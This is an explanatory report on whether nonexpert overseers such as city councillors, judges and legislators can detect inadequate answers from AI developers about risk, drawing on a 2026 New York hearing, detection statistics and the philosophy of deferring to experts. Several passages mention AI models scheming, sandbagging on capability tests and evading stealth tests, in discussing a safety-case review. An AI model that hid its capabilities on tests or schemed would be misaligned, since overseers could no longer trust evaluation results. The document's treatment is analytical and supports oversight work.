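# Can nonexpert overseers detect inadequate answers from AI developers about risk?

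## Who questions AI developers, and what makes an answer inadequate

AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now answer questions about the dangers of their systems from legislators, city councillors, judges, company directors and panels of ordinary citizens. Most of these questioners are nonexpert overseers, meaning people or bodies that have the authority to question a developer but lack the training to test its technical claims. Laws, court rulings and purchases depend on what they believe, so it matters whether they can tell a sound answer from an inadequate one.

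At a New York City Council hearing on the risks of AI on 5 October 2026, Speaker Julie Menin asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied "I don't know", and added that it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%. Dwyer said that none of those levels was acceptable, and that models should not go into training without an extremely strong case that humans can keep them under control. Menin called this "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, Associated Press). Dwyer then said that the commitment to safety was what mattered, and that OpenAI had it.

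It is unclear whether Menin was right to be annoyed. Dwyer's reply mixes an admission of ignorance, an objection to the question and, after the rebuke, a change of subject. Menin could not tell from the exchange whether OpenAI has an internal estimate that Dwyer did not know about or did not want to give.

### The overseers and the four channels

Nonexpert overseers have quite different powers. A legislature can write law and often compel testimony. The New York council was weighing proposals to make companies disclose information about their AI tools, to require third-party approval for AI systems in the city, and to give whistleblowers a share of the fines when a company breaks the law. Even a subpoena may not produce a witness, though. SpaceXAI responded to one, but Menin's office did not expect the company to send anyone, according to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks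 in the spotlight*. Judges rule on what the parties put before them. A citizens' panel is a small group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear witnesses, deliberate and report. It has whatever authority the convening body gives it.

Directors of an AI developer can demand internal documents from their own managers, but directors of a company that only buys AI are less able to get such information. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a fictional robotics firm's decision about whether to let an AI coding agent write code for robots that work beside people. Such a buyer would want a safety case for the underlying model, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use. Barrett and colleagues note that developers do not currently give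 their customers one.

Legislators also differ in how much staff help they have. In Vermont and many other US states, they have no offices and no paid staff, according to a remark in Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* Legislators without staff have to read a technical report by themselves or skip it.

Anything a developer tells an overseer about the dangers of its systems is a risk disclosure, and it arrives through one of four channels.

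Oral testimony is the most public format and the only one that lets the overseer follow up immediately. It is also hurried. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* show that the October hearing lasted just over ten hours, with 106 speakers and 830 speaking turns, an average of about 44 seconds per turn.

Written replies give the developer and its lawyers time to word answers exactly. House Democrats sought written replies in August 2026, when they sent OpenAI a list of questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). The overseer can study the replies and compare them with other texts, but a follow-up requires another letter and another wait.

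Developers describe their tests and safeguards in published risk reports, which some laws now require. These reports contain far more technical detail than hearings do, but the developer usually decides how to frame the results and may never address the overseer's question.

Confidential filings go to a government body and stay there. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell only government about current and upcoming training runs, including commercially sensitive detail. They would share test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities more widely, with other participating developers and independent experts. The government body would have to keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the legal power to respond, and be independent enough to use that power. A confidential filing can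 therefore be the fullest answer a developer gives and still do little good if nobody in government can interpret it, because outsiders who might have spotted a problem never see it.

### Five ways to answer badly

An answer is inadequate if it is false, incomplete, evasive, or more confident than its evidence allows. An answer can be overconfident because it rests on the wrong kind of evidence or on too little of the right kind. The table gives five invented examples of inadequate answers to a councillor who asks a developer, "Could your newest model help an untrained person break into a water utility's computers?"

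| Type | The developer's answer | What is wrong with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False | "No. It has never completed an attack in our tests." | The company's own logs record two completed attacks. |
| True but incomplete | "The released model refused every such request our team tried." | A contractor later reworded the requests and a third of them got through. The company leaves this out. |
| Responsive to a different question | "We employ two hundred security specialists and take infrastructure very seriously." | The councillor asked what the model can do. |
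| Unsupported by the evidence cited | "No. It did badly on a multiple-choice exam in network security." | The exam measures recall of facts. Guiding an attacker step by step is another task. |
| More confident than the evidence | "There is no chance of that. Our staff tried ten times and it failed ten times." | The test is relevant, but ten failures cannot establish "no chance". |

Whether an answer is inadequate doesn't depend on the speaker's motive. A witness may sincerely repeat a colleague's false figure, and an executive may believe the exam result settles the matter. An answer can also have several faults.

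What an overseer needs in order to notice the fault varies a great deal from row to row. The change of subject needs only the question and the answer side by side. Some questions make it especially easy to hear. At the New York hearing the city's Public Advocate, Jumaane Williams, asked the companies which guardrail they would resist hardest, and for what reason, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards* (2026). A witness who responds with a list of guardrails the company welcomes has answered something else, and no one needs a computer science degree to notice. (Whether the guardrail a witness does name is really the one the company fears most is a different matter.)

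If a developer states both its claim and its evidence, a mismatch between them often shows in the text as well. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) explain how to check whether what a company tested matches what it claims. Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. They judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised scientific questions in general, because GPQA covers only three sciences and one question format. They found it largely insufficient for a claim of general graduate-level reasoning. That claim might still be true, but the developer would need other evidence to show it. The guide concentrates on claims about what AI can do, but the same check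 applies to claims about what it cannot do, which matter most in a risk disclosure.

That check gets harder when the documents are good. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that a model lacked the abilities it would need for scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while deceiving the people in charge. Outside specialists argued in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the test results did not justify this conclusion. A careful councillor could have raised one of their objections, that behaviour on particular tasks does not show that dangerous capabilities are absent altogether. The reviewers also objected that the developer had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. The same councillor would be unlikely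 to identify either of those problems.

Nonexperts can partly check for excess confidence. If the developer says how many attempts it made, they can use simple arithmetic to check how well the results support its claim. A model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so ten failures don't rule out a model that is dangerous fairly often. But the calculation assumes that the attempts resembled what a real attacker would do, and judging that takes someone who knows how attackers work.

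An overseer cannot reliably detect a false or incomplete answer from its text alone. A false answer reads like a true one unless it contradicts something else the company has said. An incomplete answer can have the same wording as a complete one. If the contractor in the table had found nothing, "the released model refused every such request our team tried" would have been a fair reply. To tell the difference, an overseer needs facts from a former employee, a victim of an incident, an internal log, or independent verification, meaning a check by a qualified party with its own access to the system or the evidence. The New York council called former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as the companies, which at least gave it a second source.

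Technical training would not help much with these last two. A professor of computer science without access to the company's logs is in nearly the same position as the councillor. Kolt and colleagues write that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technologies, whereas policymakers who lack comparable information about AI systems cannot assess the risks for themselves. A nonexpert can, however, ask a narrower question, such as "Has anyone, inside or outside the company, got a harmful answer by rewording a request?" This leaves less room for a true but incomplete reply. The witness must disclose the contractor's result, decline to answer, or say something false, and a false statement is riskier than an omission.

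### When the answer is "we do not know"

An honest "we do not know" can be an adequate answer. If the evidence does not support an estimate, saying so matches confidence to evidence, which the man who had ten failed attempts and said "no chance" did not do. Overseers who punish the admission give the next witness a reason to offer an estimate even if no evidence supports it.

At the same hearing, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, gave a more definite forecast. He told the Council he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. The clarity of his answer is no evidence that he had better grounds for giving a probability than Dwyer had for withholding one, though a listener may well find it more satisfying than "I don't know".

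The answer "I don't know" can still be inadequate. It may be false because the company has an estimate, or it may be true only of the witness. Judging by the job titles in Chen's report, three of the four company representatives worked on policy, and the fourth, Logan Graham, ran Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. So when a policy official says "I don't know", it is worth asking whether anyone else at the company knows. A fuller answer would also say what the company has tried to measure, why the measurement falls short, and what it will refrain from doing in the meantime.

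Dwyer's reply did include something of that last kind, the standard for training new models. The useful follow-up question is whether OpenAI has made the "extremely strong case" for the models it is training now, and who outside the company has examined that case. Judged on the reported words alone, the opening "I don't know" was not inadequate, but the later appeal to OpenAI's commitment was, because Menin had asked about the size of a risk and Dwyer answered with the company's intentions.

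### Catching bad answers without doubting everything

Measuring how well an overseer detects inadequate answers requires two rates. The hit rate is the share of inadequate answers that the overseer doubts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that the overseer doubts. The hit rate alone is not enough, because an overseer who doubts every answer would get a perfect score.

Suppose two overseers each review the same 100 answers, of which 20 are inadequate and 80 are adequate. Overseer A catches 60% of the inadequate answers and wrongly doubts 20% of the adequate ones. Overseer B catches 90% of the inadequate answers but wrongly doubts 80% of the adequate ones.

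| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inadequate answers doubted (hits) | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Good answers doubted (false alarms) | 16 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Total flagged | 28 | 82 |
| Share of flags that are right | 43% | 22% |
| Inadequate answers among those accepted | 8 of 72 | 2 of 18 |

B catches six more bad answers than A but raises 48 more false alarms. An answer that B flags has a 22% chance of being inadequate, barely above the 20% chance for an answer picked at random. As the bottom row shows, B misses only two bad answers, but it accepts far fewer answers than A, so the proportion of accepted answers that are inadequate is the same for both, one in nine.

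Researchers who study detection combine the two rates into a single measure of sensitivity, the ability to doubt bad answers more than good ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In the model behind the formula, each answer gives the overseer an impression of how dubious it is. Impressions of good answers form one bell curve, and impressions of bad answers form another of the same width, centered at a more dubious point. The overseer doubts any answer that seems more dubious than a set threshold. d′ is the distance between the two peaks, and it does not depend on where the threshold sits. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the overseer cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

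For A the difference is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. For B it is 1.28 − 0.84, or about 0.4. B catches more bad answers because B's threshold is so low that nearly every answer crosses it, but B is worse at telling good answers from bad ones because they look much more alike to B.

Suppose somebody warns A that companies often mislead officials, and A becomes wary enough to catch 90% of the bad answers, as B does. If A learns nothing from the warning about which answers are bad, d′ stays at 1.1 and the false-alarm rate rises to about 57%, so A now wrongly doubts 46 good answers. This is general scepticism, which means doubting all answers more without getting better at telling good from bad. Anyone who looked only at the hit rate, which rose from 60% to 90%, would think the warning had made A a much better judge.

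General scepticism is the right policy when a missed answer could mean a disaster and checking is easy, since B's 18 catches are then better than A's 12. But checking AI developers' claims is rarely easy. If every flag took a specialist one week to check, A's original 28 flags would turn up a bad answer every 2.3 weeks on average, and B's 82 would turn one up every 4.6. General scepticism also gives developers little reason to be candid, because B has an 80% chance of disbelieving a company that answers well and a 90% chance of disbelieving one that answers badly.

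In practice, detection rates can be modest even for specialists. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts checked the system's ratings after the researchers had planted errors among them. The experts were working in their own field and had the item in front of them. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. By the formula above, their d′ was about 1.1, the same as A's, with a stricter threshold for raising a doubt. The study doesn't show how well a councillor would judge a developer's answer about cyberattacks, but it does make A look like a better overseer than the 60% alone might suggest.

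### Why so much of the evidence comes from elsewhere

Calculating either rate requires knowing which answers were bad. At a real hearing nobody knows that, at least not at the time, so no one can work out Menin's hit rate from the transcript. In an experiment, researchers can plant the flaws themselves. They give some overseers a sound answer from an AI developer and others a defective one, then check whether those who got the defective answer are more likely to doubt it.

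Few experiments of that kind have been done on overseers of AI companies, and few or none appear to date from 2025 or 2026. Barrett and colleagues come close to proposing one. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain, reason with, predict from, challenge and revise a safety case. They devised tests for each ability but have not yet tried them on anyone.

The closest experiment on actual officials measured what gets legislators' attention. For *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators about AI in late 2021, varying at random whether the message told a story or offered expert information. They then recorded who clicked a link or signed up for a webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30% over a plain message about the organisation behind the emails, and did as well as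 the expert information. None of the emails contained a planted flaw, so the study could not measure how often legislators catch flaws or see flaws that aren't there.

Other studies test how laypeople judge AI-written arguments, without involving developers or officials. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved lay judges of debates about detective puzzles towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

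Nonexperts in courts, citizens' panels and parliaments have had to judge experts' answers for much longer. Jurors weigh testimony from experts whose methods they could not reproduce, and researchers can test whether mock jurors notice a flaw in the evidence by running the same simulated trial with and without it. Citizens' panels question specialists over days instead of minutes. Some parliaments employ permanent technical staff, so researchers can study whether members with expert help ask better questions. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because in many trials an opposing side has had the chance to obtain documents and hire its own expert, while a city councillor questioning an AI developer may have neither. Where jurors do badly even with that help, there is little reason to expect the councillor to do better without it.

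## The case that nonexperts cannot judge technical answers and should delegate

Some philosophers and legal scholars think the councillor should stop trying to judge the developer's answer and hand the job to someone who can. They usually start from Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which argues that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons cannot weigh them, and that the rational course is then usually to defer.

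### When it is rational to defer

Hardwig believes things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. Nobody has time to check all such beliefs, and some people could never check some of them. He suspects he could never follow the case for relativity, however long he studied, because he lacks the mathematical ability.

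Hardwig considers an expert, A, who has evidence for a claim, and a layperson, B, who has not done the research and could not do it. B cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it, but has good reason to think that A did the research properly. Hardwig argues that B is then rational to believe the claim, even though B's evidence is only about A. Otherwise, he says, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

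Hardwig allows that B can ask A hard questions before deferring, but thinks the right questions would expose "only the more obvious" quacks and incompetents. A patient who suspects a doctor of incompetence generally has to know what doctors know to confirm it. The patient can ask other doctors, but that means relying on more experts. B might think of a devastating objection to A's claim, but only someone with A's training can tell whether it is.

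Suppose a councillor sensibly asks whether a model that failed a hacking test might have failed on purpose. The developer replies that its staff retrained the model to try harder and the score hardly changed. The councillor is no better able to judge whether this settles the matter than to answer the original question, because both are technical.

The philosopher Thomas Grundmann goes further, writing that once we know what an authority believes, our own reasoning on the question "is to be bracketed". *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023), which quotes him, objects that talk of laypeople's inferior abilities can easily seem to assume a natural ranking by intelligence. Hardwig calls the layperson inferior on the expert's subject, but he says experts are often in the same position. He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their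 colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. An AI developer's staff probably depend on one another in much the same way, so a witness can sincerely repeat a colleague's mistake.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

Hardwig grants that when experts disagree, the layperson has no method for deciding and must either suspend belief or choose on some "admittedly nonrational basis". A court cannot suspend belief for long, because it has to give a verdict.

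*Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a lightly altered version of a real US case. An electrician who smokes and has a family history of lung cancer blames his own lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals used in electrical transformers. Most scientists in the field don't believe that PCBs cause lung cancer in humans. But two tenured professors of medicine, both nationally recognised in toxicology, find his claim plausible and cite studies of mice and of exposed people. If two doctors with equally good credentials read the same studies and reach the opposite conclusion, the jury has to decide whom to believe.

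The legal scholar Scott Brewer asked what a jury could go on, in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). As Dillon sets out the argument, Brewer considers four methods and rejects them all:

- Jurors could second-guess the science directly, but they lack the knowledge to do so.
- They could look for breaches of ordinary logic, such as self-contradiction. Brewer thinks only a small percentage of these will be obvious enough for a layperson to notice.
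- They could go by demeanour, but he sees no reason to think that a persuasive manner has any particular connection with being right.
- They could go by credentials. To know which credentials count, though, they have to trust some group of experts, and they need a reason to trust that group as well. Opposing experts also often have equally good credentials, which then favour neither.

Brewer concludes that a nonexpert choosing between sincere experts with roughly equal credentials will "on average do no better" than by tossing a coin, which corresponds to a d′ of zero.

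Brewer objects to such a choice even when it turns out to be right. A court that tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light had been red or green would be correct about half the time, but nobody would accept its verdicts. Verdicts must not be arbitrary, a requirement Brewer calls intellectual due process. A legislature fails this requirement if it believes an AI witness for being more likeable, even if that witness happens to be right and the resulting law is good.

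Brewer reached the coin-toss conclusion by philosophical argument, without measuring anyone's performance. Experiments have since tested how far credentials sway jurors, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks laypeople have better evidence for judging experts than Brewer allows. Still, there is some evidence that intelligent people with long experience of hearing experts lack basic scientific concepts. Dillon cites a survey by Gatowski and colleagues of 400 US state judges, who often have to decide whether scientific testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. In the survey, 91% of the judges said a method's error rate was useful for that decision, but only 4% gave answers that clearly showed they understood the concept. Another 10% clearly misunderstood it, and the remaining answers were unclear. The judges could ask the interviewer for a definition, but only one did. Legislators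 need the same concept to assess a claim that a safeguard blocks 99% of attacks.

### The argument in steps

Put together, and applied to AI developers, the argument runs as follows.

1. To judge a technical answer by its content, an overseer must be able to assess the evidence behind it.
2. Nonexpert overseers usually lack that ability, and further questions only produce further technical answers.
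3. They must therefore defer to the expert or go by something other than content, such as credentials, reputation or demeanour.
4. Deferring is rational if the experts agree and have no stake in the matter.
5. If the experts disagree or have a stake, the overseer needs some further reason to believe one of them. Credentials, reputation and demeanour do not supply a good enough one.
6. On the dangers of an AI system, the experts usually disagree or have a stake.
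7. So a nonexpert overseer usually has no good grounds for accepting or rejecting what a developer says about those dangers.
8. Serious decisions should rest on good grounds. Someone who can assess the evidence should therefore make them, or at least settle the technical questions in them.

The claim about further questions doesn't hold in every case. The councillor who asked about water utilities and was told about two hundred security specialists didn't need to assess any evidence to see that the developer had changed the subject. The argument is strongest for answers that address the question and are well worded but wrong.

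The claim about credentials is also limited, because Brewer's coin toss applies only where the two sides are evenly matched. If nearly all the qualified scientists are on one side, a nonexpert has a decent reason to join them. Cheng's *The Consensus Rule* proposes on this basis that courts stop trying to assess the science themselves and defer to the expert community. This rule would probably settle the electrician's case.

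### When the expert is the developer

Hardwig says a layperson may rationally refuse to defer to an expert on the grounds that the expert may have an interest in the outcome, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. He adds that these grounds matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments themselves and so detect the bias.

An AI developer has an interest in what a legislature believes about its products, so Hardwig's argument doesn't require a councillor to believe OpenAI. But being entitled not to defer doesn't make the councillor any better at judging OpenAI's answers. The developer has the same interest whether or not its answer is sound, so knowing about that interest supports only general scepticism.

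People have long complained about experts who have a stake in the answer. In 1858 the US Supreme Court remarked that opposite opinions from professed experts "may be obtained in any amount" (quoted in *Trials & tribulations*, Haack, 2003). Experts can give such opinions without being dishonest. Saks (2023) cites an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic experts to review the same offenders' files and let them believe they were working for one side or the other. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. Experts whose judgement has shifted in this way are sincere, so a listener watching for signs of lying would find none.

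A developer may also hold the only evidence about an unreleased model, leaving outside experts with nothing to examine. Cheng's rule is then hard to apply, because everyone who has run the tests works for the company and there is no informed community to defer to.

The developer can also rehearse by predicting many of the questions, having lawyers remove contradictions from the answers, and sending whoever comes across best. Dillon notes that lawyers already have an incentive to look for the most charismatic expert who will support their side rather than the most knowledgeable. Rehearsing removes the logical slips and awkward moments that a layperson might have caught, but it doesn't change the underlying evidence.

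### Who should judge instead

Brewer wants the person with the legal authority to have the scientific training too, an arrangement he calls the "two-hat" model. He thinks a neutral scientific adviser would not be enough, because the nonexpert would still have to decide whether to believe the adviser. The same objection would apply to the advisory offices that some legislatures run, though their actual effect is a separate question. Dillon accepts the principle but finds the remedy impractical. Few people are expert in both law and a given science, and a general court deals with so many sciences that each judge would need training in a great many of them. He instead proposes a permanent office of scientists inside the federal courts, who would decide the technical questions before trial and testify at trial. Faigman, in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, would have courts borrow the scientific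 practice of peer review.

Specialist tribunals narrow the range of subjects a judge has to master. Since 1982 the Federal Circuit has heard all patent appeals from US district courts, and Dillon reports that its handling of technical material has had good reviews. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) proposes a federal court for the hardest scientific and technological cases of every kind.

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the most ambitious plan, an "institution for scientific judgment" that would establish the facts behind disputed public decisions. Journalists later named it the science court. He wanted to separate the scientific questions from the moral and political ones and the judges from the advocates, and to publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a permanent body of judges.

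In 1976, a task force under President Ford, chaired by Kantrowitz, worked out the procedure. Scientists on each side of a dispute would first list their factual claims, and those that both sides accepted would go straight into the report. The two sides would then argue over the rest before a panel of scientists. These judges would come from neighbouring fields, so that they would understand the dispute without having taken part in it (Banks, 1980, *The Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*). The panel would rule on each disputed claim or state that the evidence did not allow a ruling. Politicians would then decide what to do about the facts.

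According to Jurs, leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial of the science court by January 1977, but the Carter administration dropped the idea after taking office. Minnesota's governor suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed to take part, and no full-scale test took place.

Critics doubted that anyone could neatly separate facts from values, since the choice of which questions to ask depends on what people care about. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who has revived the idea of a science court, also rejects the strict division, according to Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022). But the sociologist Allan Mazur, who helped design the 1976 version, found the separation easy in the small trials that he and Kantrowitz later ran. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) gives the example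 of Love Canal, a polluted neighbourhood in New York State, where whether the chemicals had made people ill was a separate question from what the government should do for them. The equivalent for AI would be to ask how often a model helps a novice complete a cyberattack, and let the legislature decide what rate is acceptable.

Mazur refereed one of these trials, on whether power lines harm health. The leading scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreement with each other. One side sent him a list of factual claims, the other side called them vague and untestable, and the first side rewrote them. Across the various trials, opponents disagreed about far less than they had supposed, and nobody had the data to settle the disagreements that remained. Mazur concluded that the panel of judges, which was central to the original plan, was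 probably unnecessary.

This complicates the case for delegation. The useful part of the procedure was making opposing experts state their claims precisely and answer each other point by point. A referee has to organise that, but a legislative committee could ask for it without being able to judge the science.

Mazur also noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be persuaded. A developer that opposes new rules is winning as long as the legislature does nothing, so it would probably have to be compelled to take part. A science court also weighs only the evidence the two sides bring, so if the developer leaves out a contractor's damaging result, the judges will not hear of it, however well they understand the subject.

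The argument for expert regulators is that they can check for themselves whether an answer is false or incomplete, provided they have the power to read the developer's logs, interview its contractors and run its model. There are precedents for combining powers in one body. According to Jurs, Troyen Brennan proposed a body in the late 1980s that would both regulate hazardous substances and rule on disputes about them. Of all the proposals, a regulator of this kind best addresses what makes AI developers hard to question, because it deals with both the developer's control of the evidence and the overseer's lack of training.

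### Who chooses the delegates

Nonexperts who delegate must still judge the experts. In a democracy, a legislature usually has to appoint the experts, pay them, and notice if they fail or are captured, meaning they come to serve the industry they are supposed to supervise. If legislators cannot tell a good technical answer from a bad one, it is unclear how they could tell a good regulator from a bad one. This regress objection applies Brewer's complaint about credentials to whoever appoints his two-hat judges.

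Jurs describes two objections that critics of the science court raised at the time. Dorothy Nelkin doubted that anyone could find judges without a predisposition, and Richard Talbott pointed out that people competent to understand a dispute would probably already have firm views on it. Taking judges from neighbouring fields reduces the bias, but those judges know less about the subject. Impartial judges would be even harder to find for AI, because many of the people who understand the most capable models have worked for a developer or depend on one for access.

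Legislators also may not want a good delegate. Kantrowitz blamed the failure of his plan on people in Washington who praised the idea but would not help create an institution "that might not be easy to control".

Defenders of delegation can reply that the regress defeats their case only if each choice is as hard as the one before, and that judging a standing body by its record is easier than judging a single answer. Suppose one expert body is right 90% of the time and another 60%. A legislator who knows nothing about the subject learns how their past cases came out and picks the body that was right more often, tossing a coin if they tie. After one case each, the legislator picks the better body about 65% of the time. After 20 cases each, this rises to about 99%, without the legislator having to understand any of the reasoning.

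Someone outside a specialist body must also be able to check how its judgments turned out. For an aviation regulator this is fairly easy, since crashes are public. It is harder in forensic science. Saks describes an FBI review of hair comparisons, in which examiners had judged whether hair from a crime scene could have come from a suspect. The review found exaggeration in nearly all of the government reports and testimony. The examiners were a standing body of specialists whose long record in court looked fine, because a conviction does not show whether the hair evidence was sound.

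A new AI regulator would have no record, and even an established one would resemble the hair examiners more than the aviation regulator in this respect. If one model in 50 could cause a catastrophe, a regulator that approved every model without looking would be right 98% of the time. Years could pass before anyone could tell its record from a careful regulator's, and the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe. Smaller incidents would give some earlier warning if companies also had to report them to someone other than the regulator.

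Nonexperts can also look at how an expert body works, without waiting to see whether it was right. Bazelon, a federal appeals judge who reviewed the decisions of technical agencies, thought that courts should leave scientific disputes alone and check that the agency had been thorough and had stayed "within the bounds of reason". The agency had to disclose its evidence, assumptions and doubts so that outside experts and legislators could find errors that a judge would miss. A legislator can similarly check whether an AI regulator's staff ran their own tests or read the company's, whether it has ever turned a company down, and how many of its senior people came from the industry and how many went back.

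These questions are much easier to answer than whether a model can help someone attack a water utility. They expose a lazy or underfunded regulator more reliably than a captured one, which can run many tests and still interpret the results generously. Dillon reports the complaint that specialist courts are unusually prone to capture and "hide their biases behind impenetrable specialized jargon". If that happened at an AI regulator, a legislator would again be hearing a technical answer from an interested party. Secrecy would make this worse, because outside experts cannot play the role Bazelon gave them if the regulator's evidence consists of confidential filings.

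Willard (1990) argues in *Authority* that public decision-makers cannot avoid depending on experts, but that deferring to them tends to close off debate. Debate is one of the main ways outsiders discover that a regulator has gone wrong, so a legislature that took Grundmann's advice and set aside its own reasoning would be poor at supervising the regulator it had deferred to.

The reply to the regress objection therefore succeeds in part. It gives legislators a good reason to set up an expert body with its own access to the models, and easier questions to ask about that body. But legislators will still need to judge technical answers, because in the early years, and whenever they suspect capture, they will have to question the regulator much as they now question the companies. The New York council's proposal to require third-party approval for AI systems in the city already raises this problem.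 Before anyone reviews a system, the council has to decide who qualifies as a third party, who pays the reviewers and what the companies must let them see.

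## The case that nonexperts can judge technical answers under the right conditions

A layperson usually cannot follow an expert's reasons for a claim, as Hardwig argued. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, accepts this but thinks the layperson can still have reasons to believe that one expert is better placed to know than another. Jurors do something like this with eyewitnesses. They did not see the crime, but they can find out whether the witness was there and can see well.

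Goldman imagines a novice listening to two experts who disagree, and lists five sources of evidence about which one to trust: the experts' arguments and how each responds to the other's, agreement from further experts, credentials and other appraisals by people who know the field, interests and biases, and track record. His conclusion is "decidedly mixed". An overseer of an AI developer faces a further difficulty, because often the only expert present works for the company.

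### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Much of an expert's argument consists of statements that only another expert can check, so Goldman expects novices to judge a conclusion by watching how the experts deal with each other rather than by following the argument for it. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right, though either inference can fail. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a possible sign of mastery, but thinks they are much weaker evidence because a well-coached witness can give them without mastering the subject.

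An overseer could ask an AI developer to respond to a specific published criticism and check whether the reply addresses it. If outside researchers have said that a model may have deliberately underperformed on a test, the company should be able to say what it did to rule that out. But somebody has to supply the criticism, and if no rival expert has seen the test, even a bad argument from the company will go unanswered. Counting rebuttals also favours people who never concede anything, because an engineer who admits a real gap in the testing loses the point despite giving the better answer.

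Agreement among other experts is harder to check than it seems because, as Goldman warns, the number who agree means little unless they reached their views at least partly independently. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so learning that a thousand of them agree adds nothing to knowing the guru's view.

He makes the point with probabilities. Suppose expert X accepts a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. X's agreement is then four times as likely if the claim is true, and a listener who began at even odds should move to 80%. Now expert Y agrees too. The listener should multiply the odds again, by

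P(Y agrees, given that X agrees and the claim is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X agrees and the claim is false)

Suppose a listener is 80% confident that X is right, then learns that Y agrees. How much more confident the listener should become depends on the probability that Y would agree if X were right, divided by the probability that Y would agree if X were wrong. If Y is as accurate as X and worked independently, this ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, and the listener should move to 94%. If Y simply follows X, both probabilities are 1 and the listener should stay at 80%. The ratio is also 1 if Y goes along with X 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement is evidence that X is right only if Y would have been less likely to go along with a mistake. That could be because Y ran a separate experiment or checked X's reasoning for objections X had missed.

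When a developer says that outside experts agree with its risk assessment, the overseer should ask what each expert examined. Three reviewers who read the same company-run test results may catch different reasoning errors, but if the company recorded the results wrongly, all three will probably be misled. Agreement from a reviewer who ran the model is stronger evidence because that reviewer doesn't have to rely on the company's results. Four developers who agree that their industry needs no new rules provide little evidence, since they would probably say so whether or not it were true.

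Independence can be hard for outsiders to judge, though. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, which criticises Goldman's whole approach, Levy (2024) points out that scientists rely on one another all the time and usually should, and that knowing how much reliance is too much takes expertise in the field. Levy is right, but an overseer can still learn something from a cruder question, such as "Did you run this test yourself?", because anyone can understand the answer.

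Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. The people who award a doctorate vouch that its holder has mastered the methods and basic facts that they themselves accept, so the doctorate is no more reliable than their judgement. AI safety is a young field with no equivalent of a medical licence, and a company's scientists and its critics may have equally good degrees. At a hearing, it is more useful to ask whether a witness was present for the work in question, as jurors ask about eyewitnesses. A research director with a doctorate may know less about a particular test than the junior engineer who ran it.

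Interests are often easier to discover. In 1999, Friedberg and colleagues, whom Goldman cites, found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may fund studies of their more promising drugs. Still, because 95% of the company studies reached no unfavourable conclusion, a reader learns little from another such study but a good deal from a company study that does reach one. Similarly, an AI developer that reports the failure of its own safeguard is speaking against its interest, so the report deserves more weight than one saying that the safeguard held.

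Often both experts have interests that could bias them. Goldman thinks comparing those interests can still help a novice choose between the experts if one is clearly more compromised. Critics of AI companies can have interests too, such as a grant that depends on there being a danger to study. Levy notes that climate sceptics make this accusation against climate scientists, and doubts that a novice who is unsure whom to trust can work out whose incentives bias them more.

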